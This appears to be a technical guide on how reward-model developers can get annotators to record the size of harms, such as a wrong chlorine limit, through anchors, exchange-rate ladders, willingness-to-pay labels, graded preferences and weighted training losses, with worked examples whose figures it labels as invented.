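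Conditions that already have weights can serve as anchors for weighing something new. In *Quantifying the Impact of Mosquitoes on Quality of Life*, New Jersey residents compared an ordinary summer day with mosquitoes to a day with each of five conditions. Someone who finds the mosquitoes worse than severe hearing loss (0.032) but better than a wrist fracture (0.065) has placed them between those two weights without naming a number.

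### Trading people against people

According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, ten health experts evaluated 483 conditions to produce the Global Burden of Disease study's 1996 weights. They relied partly on the person trade-off, in which respondents judge how many people would have to benefit from one programme to make it as valuable as another.

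One version asked whether it was better to give 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life or to give n blind people an extra year, and varied n until the choice was a toss-up. Another compared the extra year for 1,000 healthy people with restoring n blind people to full health for a year. The formulas for the weight are

w = 1 − 1,000/n (extra life for both groups)

w = 1,000/n (extra life or a cure)

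An expert who settled on 1,250 in the version about extra life for both groups implied a weight of 0.2. To be consistent, that expert had to answer 5,000 in the version about a cure. Experts whose answers were inconsistent had to reconsider them.

Many people find the version about extra life offensive, because any weight above zero implies that a year of a blind person's life is worth less than a year of someone else's. But an expert who valued the two years equally would end up giving blindness a weight of zero, as if it were no loss of health. Annotation can avoid this problem by asking only about preventing harms. An annotator could be asked, "One measure prevents one hospital admission. How many days of stomach illness would another measure have to prevent to do as much good?"

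### Best–worst scaling

Large numbers are hard to produce, and best–worst scaling does without them. People see a short list, often of four items, and pick the two extremes. An annotator might see a bad taste, a day of stomach illness, a hospital admission and a death, and choose the most and least harmful. These two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs. Only the order of the two middle items remains unknown. After many such lists, each item gets a score:

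score = (times chosen as most harmful − times chosen as least harmful) / times shown

In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad tested this method on annotators and found that it gave more reliable results than a rating scale with the same number of annotations. Their annotators judged words and phrases by how positive or negative they were, so the result may not extend to harm.

The scores also can't be used as exchange rates. In the list above, nearly everyone will choose death as the most harmful and the bad taste as the least, which gives scores close to 1 and −1. They would make the same choices whether they thought a death was as bad as a thousand bad tastes or a billion. The method is better for ranking a long list of harms before the developer asks trade-off questions about a few of them.

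### How an anchor pulls answers towards itself

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people and asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, even though everyone could see that the number had nothing to do with the question. Valuation surveys have a similar problem called starting-point bias. When an interviewer proposes a price and then moves it up or down, people who hear a higher opening price often give a higher final answer.

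The bicycle theft used as the standard in the crime survey may also have distorted the answers. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that a preset standard was unnecessary and might worsen people's tendency to overestimate small magnitudes and underestimate large ones. Wolfgang's team kept the standard because most respondents felt more comfortable with something to compare other crimes to.

A developer can measure the pull by assigning anchors at random. Suppose half the annotators first decide whether one hospital admission is worse than the loss of 1,000 better-formatted answers, and the other half get the same question with 100,000. All of them then give their own figure. If the medians are 4,000 and 25,000 (invented figures), then

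anchor pull = ln(25,000/4,000) / ln(100,000/1,000) ≈ 0.4

A pull of 0 would mean that the anchor had no effect, and a pull of 1 would mean that the answers moved in proportion to it. The geometric mean of the two medians is 10,000, but it depends on the anchors chosen. If both anchors had been ten times lower and the pull equally strong, it would have been about 4,000. Random assignment reveals the bias, but the developer still has to choose anchors on both sides of the plausible range.

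Using several anchors at once, as in the mosquito study, keeps any single number from dominating annotators' answers. If annotators choose from a list of answers, the list should extend well beyond what the developer expects, because people may avoid its ends and treat its middle as typical. To test for this when the expected answer is about 10,000, half of the annotators could get a list from 1 to 1 million in tenfold steps, and the other half a list from 100 to 100 million. If the group with the higher list gives much higher answers, the list is influencing them.

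Surveys can also replace open-ended numeric questions with choices. Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988), in *Paired Comparison and Contingent Valuation Approaches to Morbidity Risk Valuation*, interviewed 368 shoppers in North Carolina about safer household chemicals. One risk was poisoning by the gas that forms when people mix bleach with a product containing ammonia. For some questions, shoppers said how high the price of a safer bleach would have to be before they went back to the old one. For others, they saw two bleaches with different prices and risks, and rated their preference between them on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant no preference.

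A computer used each person's first two ratings to estimate how much they would pay for a given cut in risk, then designed three more pairs in which they should like both options about equally. If a 10 per cent cut seemed to be worth $2 to someone, a bleach with a 20 per cent cut would cost $4 more than the old one. Annotators could use the same method to find how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. But a careless answer at the start would influence all the later pairs. The form of the question also changes the result, since paired comparisons gave higher values than the open question about price for all four injuries in the study.

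### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fixed cases that everyone rates along with the item of interest. Researchers use them to correct for differences in how people use the same scale. Despite the name, they have nothing to do with anchoring bias. They have no set values, so they can't pull answers towards a number.

Gary King and his colleagues demonstrated this in 2004 with a question about how much say people had in their government. People in China reported having more say than people in Mexico, but they also rated the fictional citizens in the vignettes higher. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

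The same correction could work for harm ratings, although these figures are invented.

| Harm rating, 0–100 | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette: one day of stomach illness | 50 | 20 |
| Vignette: one hospital admission | 90 | 50 |
| New item: bad advice about an electrical repair | 70 | 60 |

Judging by the raw ratings, Annotator 1 seems to take the electrical advice more seriously than Annotator 2. But Annotator 1 placed it between the two vignettes, while Annotator 2 considered it worse than a hospital admission.

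The correction works only if everyone pictures the same thing when they read a vignette and each person uses the scale the same way for vignettes and real items. If one annotator imagines an hour in hospital and another imagines a month, their answers aren't comparable. Comparing an item with the vignettes doesn't require a statistical model, unlike the Rasch calibration of strictness, but it shows only where the item falls among them, not how many days of illness are as bad as one hospital admission.

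### A ladder for the chlorine example

To get exchange rates, the developer can arrange a few anchors in a ladder and ask annotators a trade-off question about each pair of neighbouring rungs. The ladder below uses one better-formatted answer as its unit. The figures are invented, and nobody has tested such a ladder on annotators.

| Harm or benefit | How the developer sets the value | Value |
|---|---|---|
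| Harm: one person spends several nights in hospital and recovers | Equals 50 days of stomach illness | 10,000 |
| Harm: one person has stomach illness for one day | Equals 200 better-formatted answers | 200 |
| Benefit: an answer saves the operator an hour of work | Equals 15 better-formatted answers | 15 |
| Harm: one person notices a bad taste in the water | 1,000 equal one admission (target sheet) | 10 |
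| Benefit: one reader gets a better-formatted answer | The unit | 1 |

The ladder can replace the earlier assumption that each severity level counts ten times as much as the one below it. On the ladder, a day of stomach illness counts as much as 20 bad tastes.

Suppose the friendly response with the wrong chlorine limit is also better formatted, which is worth one unit. Suppose too that the operator has a 10 per cent chance of acting on the wrong limit, in which case one user in a hundred goes to hospital. For a household of four, the expected harm is 0.1 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.004 admissions. At 10,000 units per admission, that is 40 units, which outweighs the benefit of the formatting. Formatting would decide the choice only if the expected number of admissions were below 0.0001.

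Published disability weights can provide a rough check on a rung. In the mosquito study, stomach flu has a weight of 0.281, so 50 days of it equal about 14 days of being dead in lost health. A five-day hospital admission with no other effects would equal at most five days of being dead, because the maximum weight is 1. The figure of 50 is therefore too high unless the anchor includes weeks of recovery, or the developer also wants to count fear and lost wages. Disability weights measure only lost health, so the description should state what else the anchor covers.

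### When the direct answer contradicts the ladder

If one admission equals 50 days of stomach illness and one such day equals 200 better-formatted answers, then one admission should equal 50 × 200 = 10,000 better-formatted answers. An auditor can ask a separate group of annotators for this rate directly. If their median answer is 800, the ladder's figure is 12.5 times as large, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

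The auditor should first check whether chance could explain the gap. If each of the three rates has a margin of error of a factor of two either way, and the errors are independent, the margin for the discrepancy is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, and the discrepancy of 12.5 is well outside it.

A second route up the ladder can then help find the fault. The auditor asks how many bad tastes equal an admission and how many better-formatted answers equal a bad taste. If the answers are 1,000 and 10, this route also gives 10,000, and the direct question is probably at fault. People may be reluctant to give such large numbers, just as respondents in the crime survey compressed large differences. If the answers are 80 and 10, the route gives 800, and the auditor should look for a problem in the questions about stomach illness. Annotators may have imagined a milder illness when comparing it with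 an admission than when comparing it with formatting.

The auditor can also show annotators the contradiction and ask which answer they would change, as the experts had to with their person trade-offs. It is best to keep the original answers, because some people will simply change whichever number is easiest. Averaging the two answers would give a figure that neither method supports, since the geometric mean of 800 and 10,000 is about 2,800.

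If the contradiction remains, the policy lead can choose a rate and record the reason, or the developer can work with the whole range from 800 to 10,000. Many labels will be the same at any rate in that range. In the household example, 0.004 admissions count as 3.2 units at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one, so the harm exceeds the 1 unit for formatting at both rates. For a pair where the only benefit is better formatting for one reader, the rate affects the label only if the expected number of admissions is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 800. The developer can send those pairs to the policy lead or leave them out of the training data.

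Passing the test shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. Annotators who remember their earlier answers can multiply them and get 10,000, even if they misjudged both rungs. Asking separate groups prevents this, but it can't reveal a bias that all the groups share.

### Harms that people refuse to trade

Some annotators will object that no amount of better formatting could make up for putting someone in hospital. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon argues that we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. A ladder instead adds up the viewers' small losses, which will outweigh the technician's pain if there are enough viewers.

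This view is hard to reconcile with how often people accept small risks of grave harm for small benefits, for example when they drive to a restaurant. The ladder also challenges it, because someone who would accept 50 days of stomach illness in place of one admission, and 200 worse-formatted answers in place of each day, seems committed to accepting 10,000 worse-formatted answers in place of the admission. To reject that conclusion, they have to reject one of the steps or deny that such comparisons can be chained. Some philosophers do deny that they can be chained, so rejecting the conclusion isn't necessarily a mistake.

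Annotators need an option such as "no number would be enough". The developer should count these answers separately, because replacing them with a huge number would distort the average, and dropping them would hide the objection. Asking annotators why they chose this option can identify those who did so only because the trade-off was hard to work out.

Annotators can accommodate the objection by applying a threshold before they use the ladder. For example, they could reject any response with more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a death, whatever its benefits, and use the ladder for the rest. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar one-in-a-million rule for the most dangerous requests. A threshold of zero would not work, because almost any advice about drinking water has a tiny chance of killing someone.

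Suppose the wrong chlorine limit would kill one user in 10,000 if the operator acted on it, and there is again a 10 per cent chance that the operator does. For the household of four, the chance of a death is about 40 in 1,000,000, so the response fails. A correct answer with one slightly unclear sentence might carry a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of a death, so the annotator would use the ladder to decide how much the sentence matters.

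The policy lead should consider the number of similar answers when setting the threshold. If the threshold is a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death per answer, 10 million answers could cause ten deaths even if every answer passes. The threshold should also apply to unhelpful responses, because an operator who gets no answer may guess the limit and poison people anyway.

If both responses fail, annotators should still choose the one with fewer expected deaths. They should also record how many deaths they expect from each response, not just that it failed.

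## Keeping the size of a difference in the recorded label

An annotator may study the facts about a water supply and conclude that the wrong chlorine limit in response A would put 40 people in hospital. If the form offers only two buttons, the recorded label is "B is better", the same label it would be if A's only fault were a spelling mistake. To preserve the size of the difference, a developer needs a form that records it and a training method that uses it. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of annotators and reward models rather than valuation surveys, but very little of it concerns grave harm.

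### What a near-unanimous vote means

The formula given earlier for fitting reward models is called the Bradley–Terry model. In shorter notation, it is:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, this means minimising the loss

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use two pairs of responses to illustrate how votes can miss the size of a difference. Nearly everyone would choose the same response in each pair, but the worse response has an obvious spelling error in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same gap because the votes are the same.

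*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) helps to explain why. It derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model, in which the difference between two responses varies randomly around an average with spread s. The chance of preferring B is then σ(average difference / s), and Bradley–Terry is the case where s is 1. An average difference of 3 with a spread of 1 and an average difference of 0.3 with a spread of 0.1 both give B about 95 per cent of the votes. A spelling error can be like the second case, since it hardly matters but nobody doubts that it is an error.

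More votes would measure agreement more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much is at stake. Developers rarely have extra votes anyway. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each pair appears only once in most public datasets. If between 30 and 70 per cent of annotators prefer a response, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence level. And if everyone agrees, no finite gap fits best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The learned gap then depends on things like when training stops.

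Lin and colleagues suggest training on the pairs with the largest and most consistent score gaps, and report that this improved both reward models and the AI systems trained with them. But the gaps come from a reward model that was trained only on which response won. A pair in which one response gives a wrong but plausible chlorine limit could easily get a small gap, and the filter would then remove one of the pairs that matter most.

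### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only the winners of pairwise comparisons can always find the AI system a developer most prefers. Their proof uses just two prompts.

Suppose two systems are identical except that System 1 gives the right chlorine limit where System 2 gives a wrong one, and System 2 writes a nicer birthday message. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one thinks the chlorine limit matters more and prefers System 1, while the other thinks the birthday message matters more and prefers System 2. Their annotators would produce the same labels, so any algorithm must select the same system for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong one.

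This is correct, but its practical implications are limited. The theorem allows for every possible set of priorities, including those of a developer who cares more about birthday messages than poisoned water. An algorithm that assumed poisoning matters more would satisfy any developer likely to exist. The proof shows that the priorities have to come from somewhere other than the winners, but a policy lead could supply them instead of annotators, for instance as weights for each severity level.

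Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for them, in the form of willingness to pay (WTP). If an annotator would pay w to replace response A with response B, the reward model minimises

(r(B) − r(A) − w)²

The scores are now in units of money, so one improvement worth $5 counts as much as five worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given accurate values for every possible pair, the system with the highest average score is always the most preferred one. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to an annotator however much they have already spent.

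### What 25,000 payments showed

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay (WTP) judgements from five annotators. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI systems, and from an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators estimated that stating a payment made each item take about 6 to 10 per cent longer, a figure Whitfill and Slocum call anecdotal.

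To test the labels, the researchers compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains an AI system on winners without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the stated payments as its training target. In one experiment, annotators judged pairs of systems that differed on only three prompts. With so few prompts, a person can say which system they prefer overall, so the researchers could check whether each method selected that system. In another experiment, they trained a language model on the full dataset and tested it on new pairs.

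| Test | Winners only | With WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the preferred system (401 trials) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Selected the preferred system, when the methods disagreed (48 trials) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favoured the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Favoured the preferred response, pairs weighted by WTP | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favoured the preferred response, pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
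| Favoured the preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favoured the preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rated importance and sorted the pairs into substance and style. Training with payments barely changed how often the system favoured the preferred response. However, the system got more of the pairs with higher stated values right and fewer of the style pairs, as a developer worried about magnitude would want.

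The first experiment is the most convincing, because it compares each method with people's overall preferences and the difference is statistically significant. However, annotators who had just put figures on three differences may have used the same figures to choose between the systems. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to favour a positive result.

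In the full training experiment, the size of the benefit depends heavily on β, a setting that controls how far training can move the system from its starting point. Payments improved the WTP-weighted result by 3.9 percentage points at the β used in the table, 28.4 points at a lower β and 5.4 points at a higher one. Payments helped at all three settings, so the benefit is probably real, but 3.9 points is not a reliable estimate of its size. On Arena-Hard, a test of win rates against GPT-4, the system trained with payments won 5.9 per cent of comparisons and the system trained without them won 3.8 per cent.

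Whitfill and Slocum also ran a simulation in which a reward model supplied perfectly consistent values. Training on these values raised the average reward by 50 per cent more than training on winners did, and the advantage was greatest for pairs with a large difference. This shows what accurate values could achieve, but human annotators are unlikely to be as consistent.

### Did the payments measure harm?

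According to the paper's appendix, annotators stated the most they would be happy to spend to get the preferred response. These payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of experiments in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. In the cheap talk experiments described earlier, however, hypothetical votes differed widely from real ones for three of the four causes.

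A bigger problem for measuring harm is that the annotator may not be the person who benefits from a correct answer. An annotator who doesn't run a waterworks has no personal use for the right chlorine limit, and could honestly say they would pay a dollar for it. To capture the harm to 40 other people, survey designers would have to ask what preventing that harm is worth, or how many hospital admissions would be equally bad.

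For some items in the dataset, the researchers didn't ask for payments but set the value of a reference improvement at 1 and asked annotators to value everything else relative to it. They combined both kinds of answers to get a larger sample. They also suggest dividing each annotator's values by that person's standard deviation, so that answers from someone who thinks in cents can be compared with answers from someone who thinks in hundreds of dollars. This works if all annotators get a similar mix of items. If one sees only spelling errors and another sees only dangerous medical advice, the division makes the two sets of differences look equally large.

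The paper's example of a high value, 6.34, comes from a question about common data structures in programming. The better response lists several, and the worse one is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The example of a low value, 0.13, is a pair of accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one slightly more formal than the other. Annotators can evidently tell a useless answer from a slightly clumsy one. But "#NAME?" harms nobody, so the example doesn't show that they would pay more to avoid 400 hospital admissions than 4.

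Whitfill and Slocum report no scope test, which is an important gap because WTP answers are prone to scope insensitivity. They did check that the values contain information. A system trained on payments predicted new payments with a mean squared error 56 per cent lower than one trained on winners. That rules out pure noise, but a system trained to predict payments should predict them better anyway. Annotators also agreed on only about 67 per cent of a small shared set, and each training item had a value from only one annotator.

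### Cheaper ways to record size

A graded preference, such as "slightly better" or "much better", is quicker to give than a sum of money. A developer must then decide how to turn these words into numbers for training. The table compares the main options, where g is r(chosen) − r(rejected).

| Label and its use | Loss for one pair | What it assumes about units |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | −ln σ(g) | Every pair matters equally |
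| WTP as a target | (g − w)² | Equal sums of money have equal value |
| Strength as a margin | −ln σ(g − m) | Each step up in strength adds a fixed amount to the score gap |
| Strength as a weight | −m ln σ(g) | A pair at strength 3 matters as much as three pairs at strength 1 |
| Strength as a probability | −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g) | A stronger preference is one that more people share |
| Severity as a weight | −w ln σ(g) | The weights are true ratios of harm |

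For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to choose the better response and label it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". One version of the loss gave these labels margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The margins made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference, but large margins made it less accurate on similar pairs and pushed scores towards the extremes.

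The strength labels carried information. The safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94 per cent of the "significantly better" safety pairs and only 55 per cent of the "negligibly better" ones. Meta's annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35 per cent of the safety pairs, and in those pairs this label couldn't distinguish a mildly unsafe response from a deadly one.

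According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because the benefits had diminished as data grew. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most developers reduce graded labels to a winner and a loser, and that no way of using the strength of preference has become standard. An auditor who finds a strength question on the form should therefore check whether training uses the answers.

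Nvidia researchers had more success with weights. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and coded the answers 1, 2 and 3. Reward models scored 92.7 on the benchmark RewardBench when training used these values as weights, and 91.5 when it used them as margins or ignored them. On the benchmark's safety questions, however, margins did best, scoring 94.6, compared with 93.2 for weights and 90.5 when training ignored the values. The training data excluded unsafe content, so the experiment can't show how well such labels work for grave harms.

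Wang and colleagues report that annotators often disagreed about the strength of a preference, with a weighted κ of only 0.489 on the raw labels. They then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even these were far apart, which raised κ to 0.843. Removing pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. Keeping only the most similar labels suits matters of taste, but it could be dangerous for factual errors. If three annotators find the friendly chlorine response slightly better and a fourth notices that the limit it gives would poison people, the filter discards the fourth label.

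The numbers chosen for each level are arbitrary, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper compared margins, weights and probabilities on the same data, starting from three language models. With the HelpSteer2 data, margins were the best of the three on RewardBench for one model, weights for another and probabilities for the third. Using probabilities such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest also confuses the size of a difference with agreement about it, since everyone may agree that a spelling error makes a response slightly worse.

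Afsharrad and colleagues' own method learns from the data where one level ends and the next begins. Its simplest version assumes that an annotator says "slightly better" when the score gap falls between two cut-offs and "better" when it falls above the higher one, with some random error. This method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of dataset and language model. Shifting the labels by one level barely affected the method, because the cut-offs moved to compensate. That is useful if annotators are uniformly harsh or lenient, but it also shows that the scores depend on how the levels relate to each other and not on how much harm each level describes.

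The paper also reports that the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5, and describes this as a large drop in the severity of errors. "Severity" here means how confidently the reward model was wrong, not how much harm would follow. The comparison is also doubtful because reward scores have no fixed unit, and the method's penalty on large cut-offs may shrink all the gaps, including those on correctly ranked pairs. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

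An alternative is to ask annotators which of two differences is larger, without using numbers. An annotator might say that correcting the chlorine limit matters more than improving a birthday message. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover such answers, because they compare differences across prompts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses these comparisons to infer margins. Its method improved accuracy on pairs with small differences but reduced it on pairs with large ones, which matter most to a developer concerned with magnitude.

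*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons by strength, so that it doesn't matter if one person says "clear" more readily than another. With labels of "slight" and "clear", this improved results on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed improved results by 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to noise in the stated strengths and a shortage of comparisons with different labels. Agreement may well be the better signal for predicting which response wins a comparison, but it has the same weakness as the Bradley–Terry gap for judging how much harm a response could do.

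### One grave error against two stylistic gains

This example, adapted from one by Whitfill and Slocum, shows how these choices can change the outcome. System A gives a household of four the right chlorine limit, while System B gives a wrong one. B's answers to two other prompts, about a recipe and a birthday message, are better formatted. Under the exchange rates from the earlier ladder, the wrong limit does 40 units of harm and each formatting improvement is worth 1 unit. All these figures are invented.

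Suppose training can only make the AI system more like A on all three prompts or more like B on all three. Let t be the score advantage that A's responses receive on every prompt. Raising t reduces the loss on the chlorine pair but increases it on the other two. The table shows the value of t that minimises the total loss, and training selects A if that value is positive.

| Label | Chlorine, recipe, message | Use in training | Best t | System selected |
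|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | A, B, B | Standard loss | −0.69 | B |
| Four-point strength | 3, 1, 1 | Margin | −1.03 | B |
| Four-point strength | 3, 1, 1 | Weight | 0.41 | A |
| Four-point strength | 3, 2, 2 | Weight | −0.29 | B |
| Severity | 40, 1, 1 | Weight | 3.00 | A |
| WTP | $40, $1, $1 | Target | 12.67 | A |

With weights, the best t is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chlorine weight to the sum of the other two. For the severity label, this is ln(40/2), or about 3. For the strength label, t depends on whether annotators call the better formatting "slightly better" (1) or "better" (2). Even if they always choose "slightly better", four such improvements outweigh the wrong limit, which has a strength of 3. They would still outweigh it if the supply served 40,000 people. The severity weight would rise from 40 to 400,000, but the strength label would stay at 3 because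 the scale has no higher level.

Adding a margin selects the wrong system here, however large the margin is. A margin raises the score gap that training aims for, but the influence of any one pair on t is at most 1. When t is 0, each formatting pair pulls towards B with a force of at least 0.5 and the chlorine pair pulls towards A with a force of just under 1, so two trivial pairs always outweigh one grave pair.

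Most reward models are flexible enough to score A's answer higher on chlorine and B's answers higher on the other prompts, so this conflict doesn't arise. Severity weights may then hardly affect the scores. If 19 out of 20 annotators choose the same answer, the best-fitting score gap is 2.9 whether the pair has a weight of 1 or 40, because the weight multiplies the loss from all 20 votes. The conflict returns when the developer trains the AI system to maximise its average score over all prompts, because the chlorine limit again counts no more than the birthday message. To prevent this, the developer can use severity as a target for the score gap, as with WTP, or apply the weights again when training the AI system. DPO has no separate reward model, so weights in its loss affect the AI system directly.

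### When a few labels dominate training

A label that can record very large harms can also record very large mistakes. Suppose 10 annotators value a correction at 40 units and another accidentally types 40,000. The mean is about 3,670, and training with a squared-error loss pushes a model's prediction toward the mean. The median is still 40, so using it protects against typing errors, but it would also hide the judgment of one annotator who was right about a danger the others had missed. It is safer to send such outliers to a specialist before deciding whether to drop them.

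Correct labels can cause trouble too. Suppose 999 pairs have a weight of 1 and one pair, about a hospital admission, has a weight of 10,000. That pair makes up 91 per cent of the total weight. Statisticians measure the problem with the effective number of labels:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is 1.2, so a developer who paid for 1,000 labels has little more information than one label would give. The table compares some common limits on the same invented dataset.

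| Treatment | Weight of the grave pair | Share of total weight | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 91% | 1.2 |
| Raise weights to the power 0.8 | 1,585 | 61% | 2.7 |
| Cap weights at 100 | 100 | 9% | 110 |
| Use 1 + log₁₀(weight) | 5 | 0.5% | 984 |
| Use 100 different grave pairs instead of one | 100 each | 91% together | 121 |

A cap is simple, but it erases all differences above it, so one admission and 400 admissions get the same weight. The logarithm preserves the order of the differences but lets six formatting improvements outweigh an admission. Raising weights to the power 0.8 keeps the scope elasticity at the target sheet's minimum, but the effective number of labels remains tiny. Any limit strong enough to make training stable brings back some of the insensitivity to magnitude that the weights were meant to correct.

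The last row avoids this by collecting more grave pairs and dividing the weight among them. The subject keeps its overall influence, but no single label decides the result. The drawback is the cost of finding or writing 100 different prompts where a mistake could put someone in hospital, and of having specialists check them. A developer who can't afford that could at least get several independent labels for the most heavily weighted pairs, which guards against careless mistakes but doesn't make the prompts more varied.

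Ranking each annotator's comparisons, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, also limits extreme values. A payment of $1,000,000 has the same effect as one of $100 if each is its annotator's highest. A developer who uses ranks therefore has to get the ratios between harms from another source, such as a reference anchor.

Annotators may also learn to exaggerate. If they know that a "severe" label gets more weight, those who care strongly about a subject have a reason to use it more often, as do those who expect reviewers to punish a missed danger more than a false alarm. This is a conjecture, and the incentives could work the other way. For example, Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses for agreeing with other annotators, which gives people a reason to give typical ratings even when they see an unusual danger.

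Giving annotators a fixed budget, for example 100 points to divide among 20 pairs, can curb exaggeration because a high value for one pair leaves fewer points for the rest. Whitfill and Slocum mention fixed budgets as a subject for future work. However, a budget also makes values depend on the batch. A grave error could get 80 points in a batch of otherwise trivial pairs but only 20 in a batch with four other errors just as grave. Putting the same few reference pairs in every batch would let the developer correct for this. A quota on "severe" labels has a similar flaw, because an annotator who has used it up must label the next severe error "moderate".

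The developer could instead hide the weights from annotators, which removes one reason to exaggerate but also makes it harder for them to object if the relative weights are wrong. It may be better to ask annotators for facts that a specialist can check, such as the severity level and the number of people harmed, and calculate the weight afterwards. To exaggerate, an annotator would then have to make a false claim that a specialist could catch, such as that a bad taste in the water sends people to hospital.

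## Checking that a remedy worked

Suppose a developer adds a fact panel to the chlorine items, and the mean harm rating for a mistake that puts 400 people in hospital rises from 62 to 71 (invented figures). The annotators may have become more sensitive to magnitude, or the panel may just have alarmed them, in which case the rating for a mistake that harms 4 people has probably risen too. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on annotators, so a developer needs a pilot that can distinguish these explanations before paying for thousands of labels.

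### A pilot that compares remedies

The procedure below follows ordinary experimental practice, but no study cited here has used it to compare these remedies. A computer randomly assigns each annotator to the existing protocol or to one that adds a fact panel, a stakes-aware guideline, a severity scale or reference anchors. It must assign people rather than items, because someone who has read the guideline can't forget it for the next item. All the groups work in the same weeks, for the same pay, on the same test items. If the guideline group gets an hour of practice, the other groups should get an hour of practice on something unrelated to stakes. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the guideline helped or whether any extra hour of practice would have done the same.

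Every group also needs the same facts. If only the panel group learns that a wrong limit would harm 400 people, the pilot tests whether information helps, which it probably does. To test the panel itself, the developer has to put the same figures in the prompt text for the other groups.

The test items should come from subjects that the instructions never mention. An annotator who learned a rule from an example about a water pump may do well on another pump but show no improvement on a drug dose. In the delivery game of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training on one of the two rules did not carry over to a second game. The developer could write 20 items about medicines, electrical repairs and tax, each with a small and a large version. In a split-sample design, each annotator sees ten small versions and ten large ones. An annotator's magnitude effect is their mean rating for the large versions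 minus their mean rating for the small ones, and the developer compares the average effect between groups. A few extra items about water pumps will show whether annotators learned the rule but failed to apply it elsewhere.

If the effect varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups requires about 63 people in each group. Testing four remedies gives the developer four chances of a lucky result, and a significance threshold strict enough to account for this raises the requirement to about 90 people per group.

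### Separating magnitude from alarm

Descriptions of large harms tend to be dramatic. If a panel mentions "mass poisoning" for the town and "illness" for the household, annotators can rate the words without considering the number. An exact figure also makes a risk look official, so annotators may react to the presence of a number and give the same rating whether it is 4 or 400.

Vivid presentation can even make people less sensitive to magnitude. *Frozen by stress* describes an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which people offered about as much to save one panda as to save four when the presentation appealed to their feelings. When dots stood for the pandas, people offered more for four. So a developer who adds a patient's story to the panel to make annotators care could raise the ratings but shrink the difference between them.

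The control for this is to vary the wording and the number independently. In the plain version of a chlorine item, 4 or 400 people "have severe stomach pain and need hospital treatment". In the vivid version, the same number of people "double up in agony until an ambulance rushes them to hospital". A doctor should confirm that both versions describe the same level on the severity scale, because annotators who think the vivid patients are sicker have a good reason to rate the harm higher.

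The two texts should also be about equally long. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave language models moral dilemmas preceded by short, unrelated stories. Some stories were unpleasant (a foul smell), some pleasant (a picnic) and some neutral (getting ready for work). In one small model, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the moral choice by more than 30 percentage points, even in dilemmas with a clear answer. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most about 10 points in any model. Without the neutral stories, the researchers would have attributed the whole drop to unpleasantness, when it came largely from adding any text at all.

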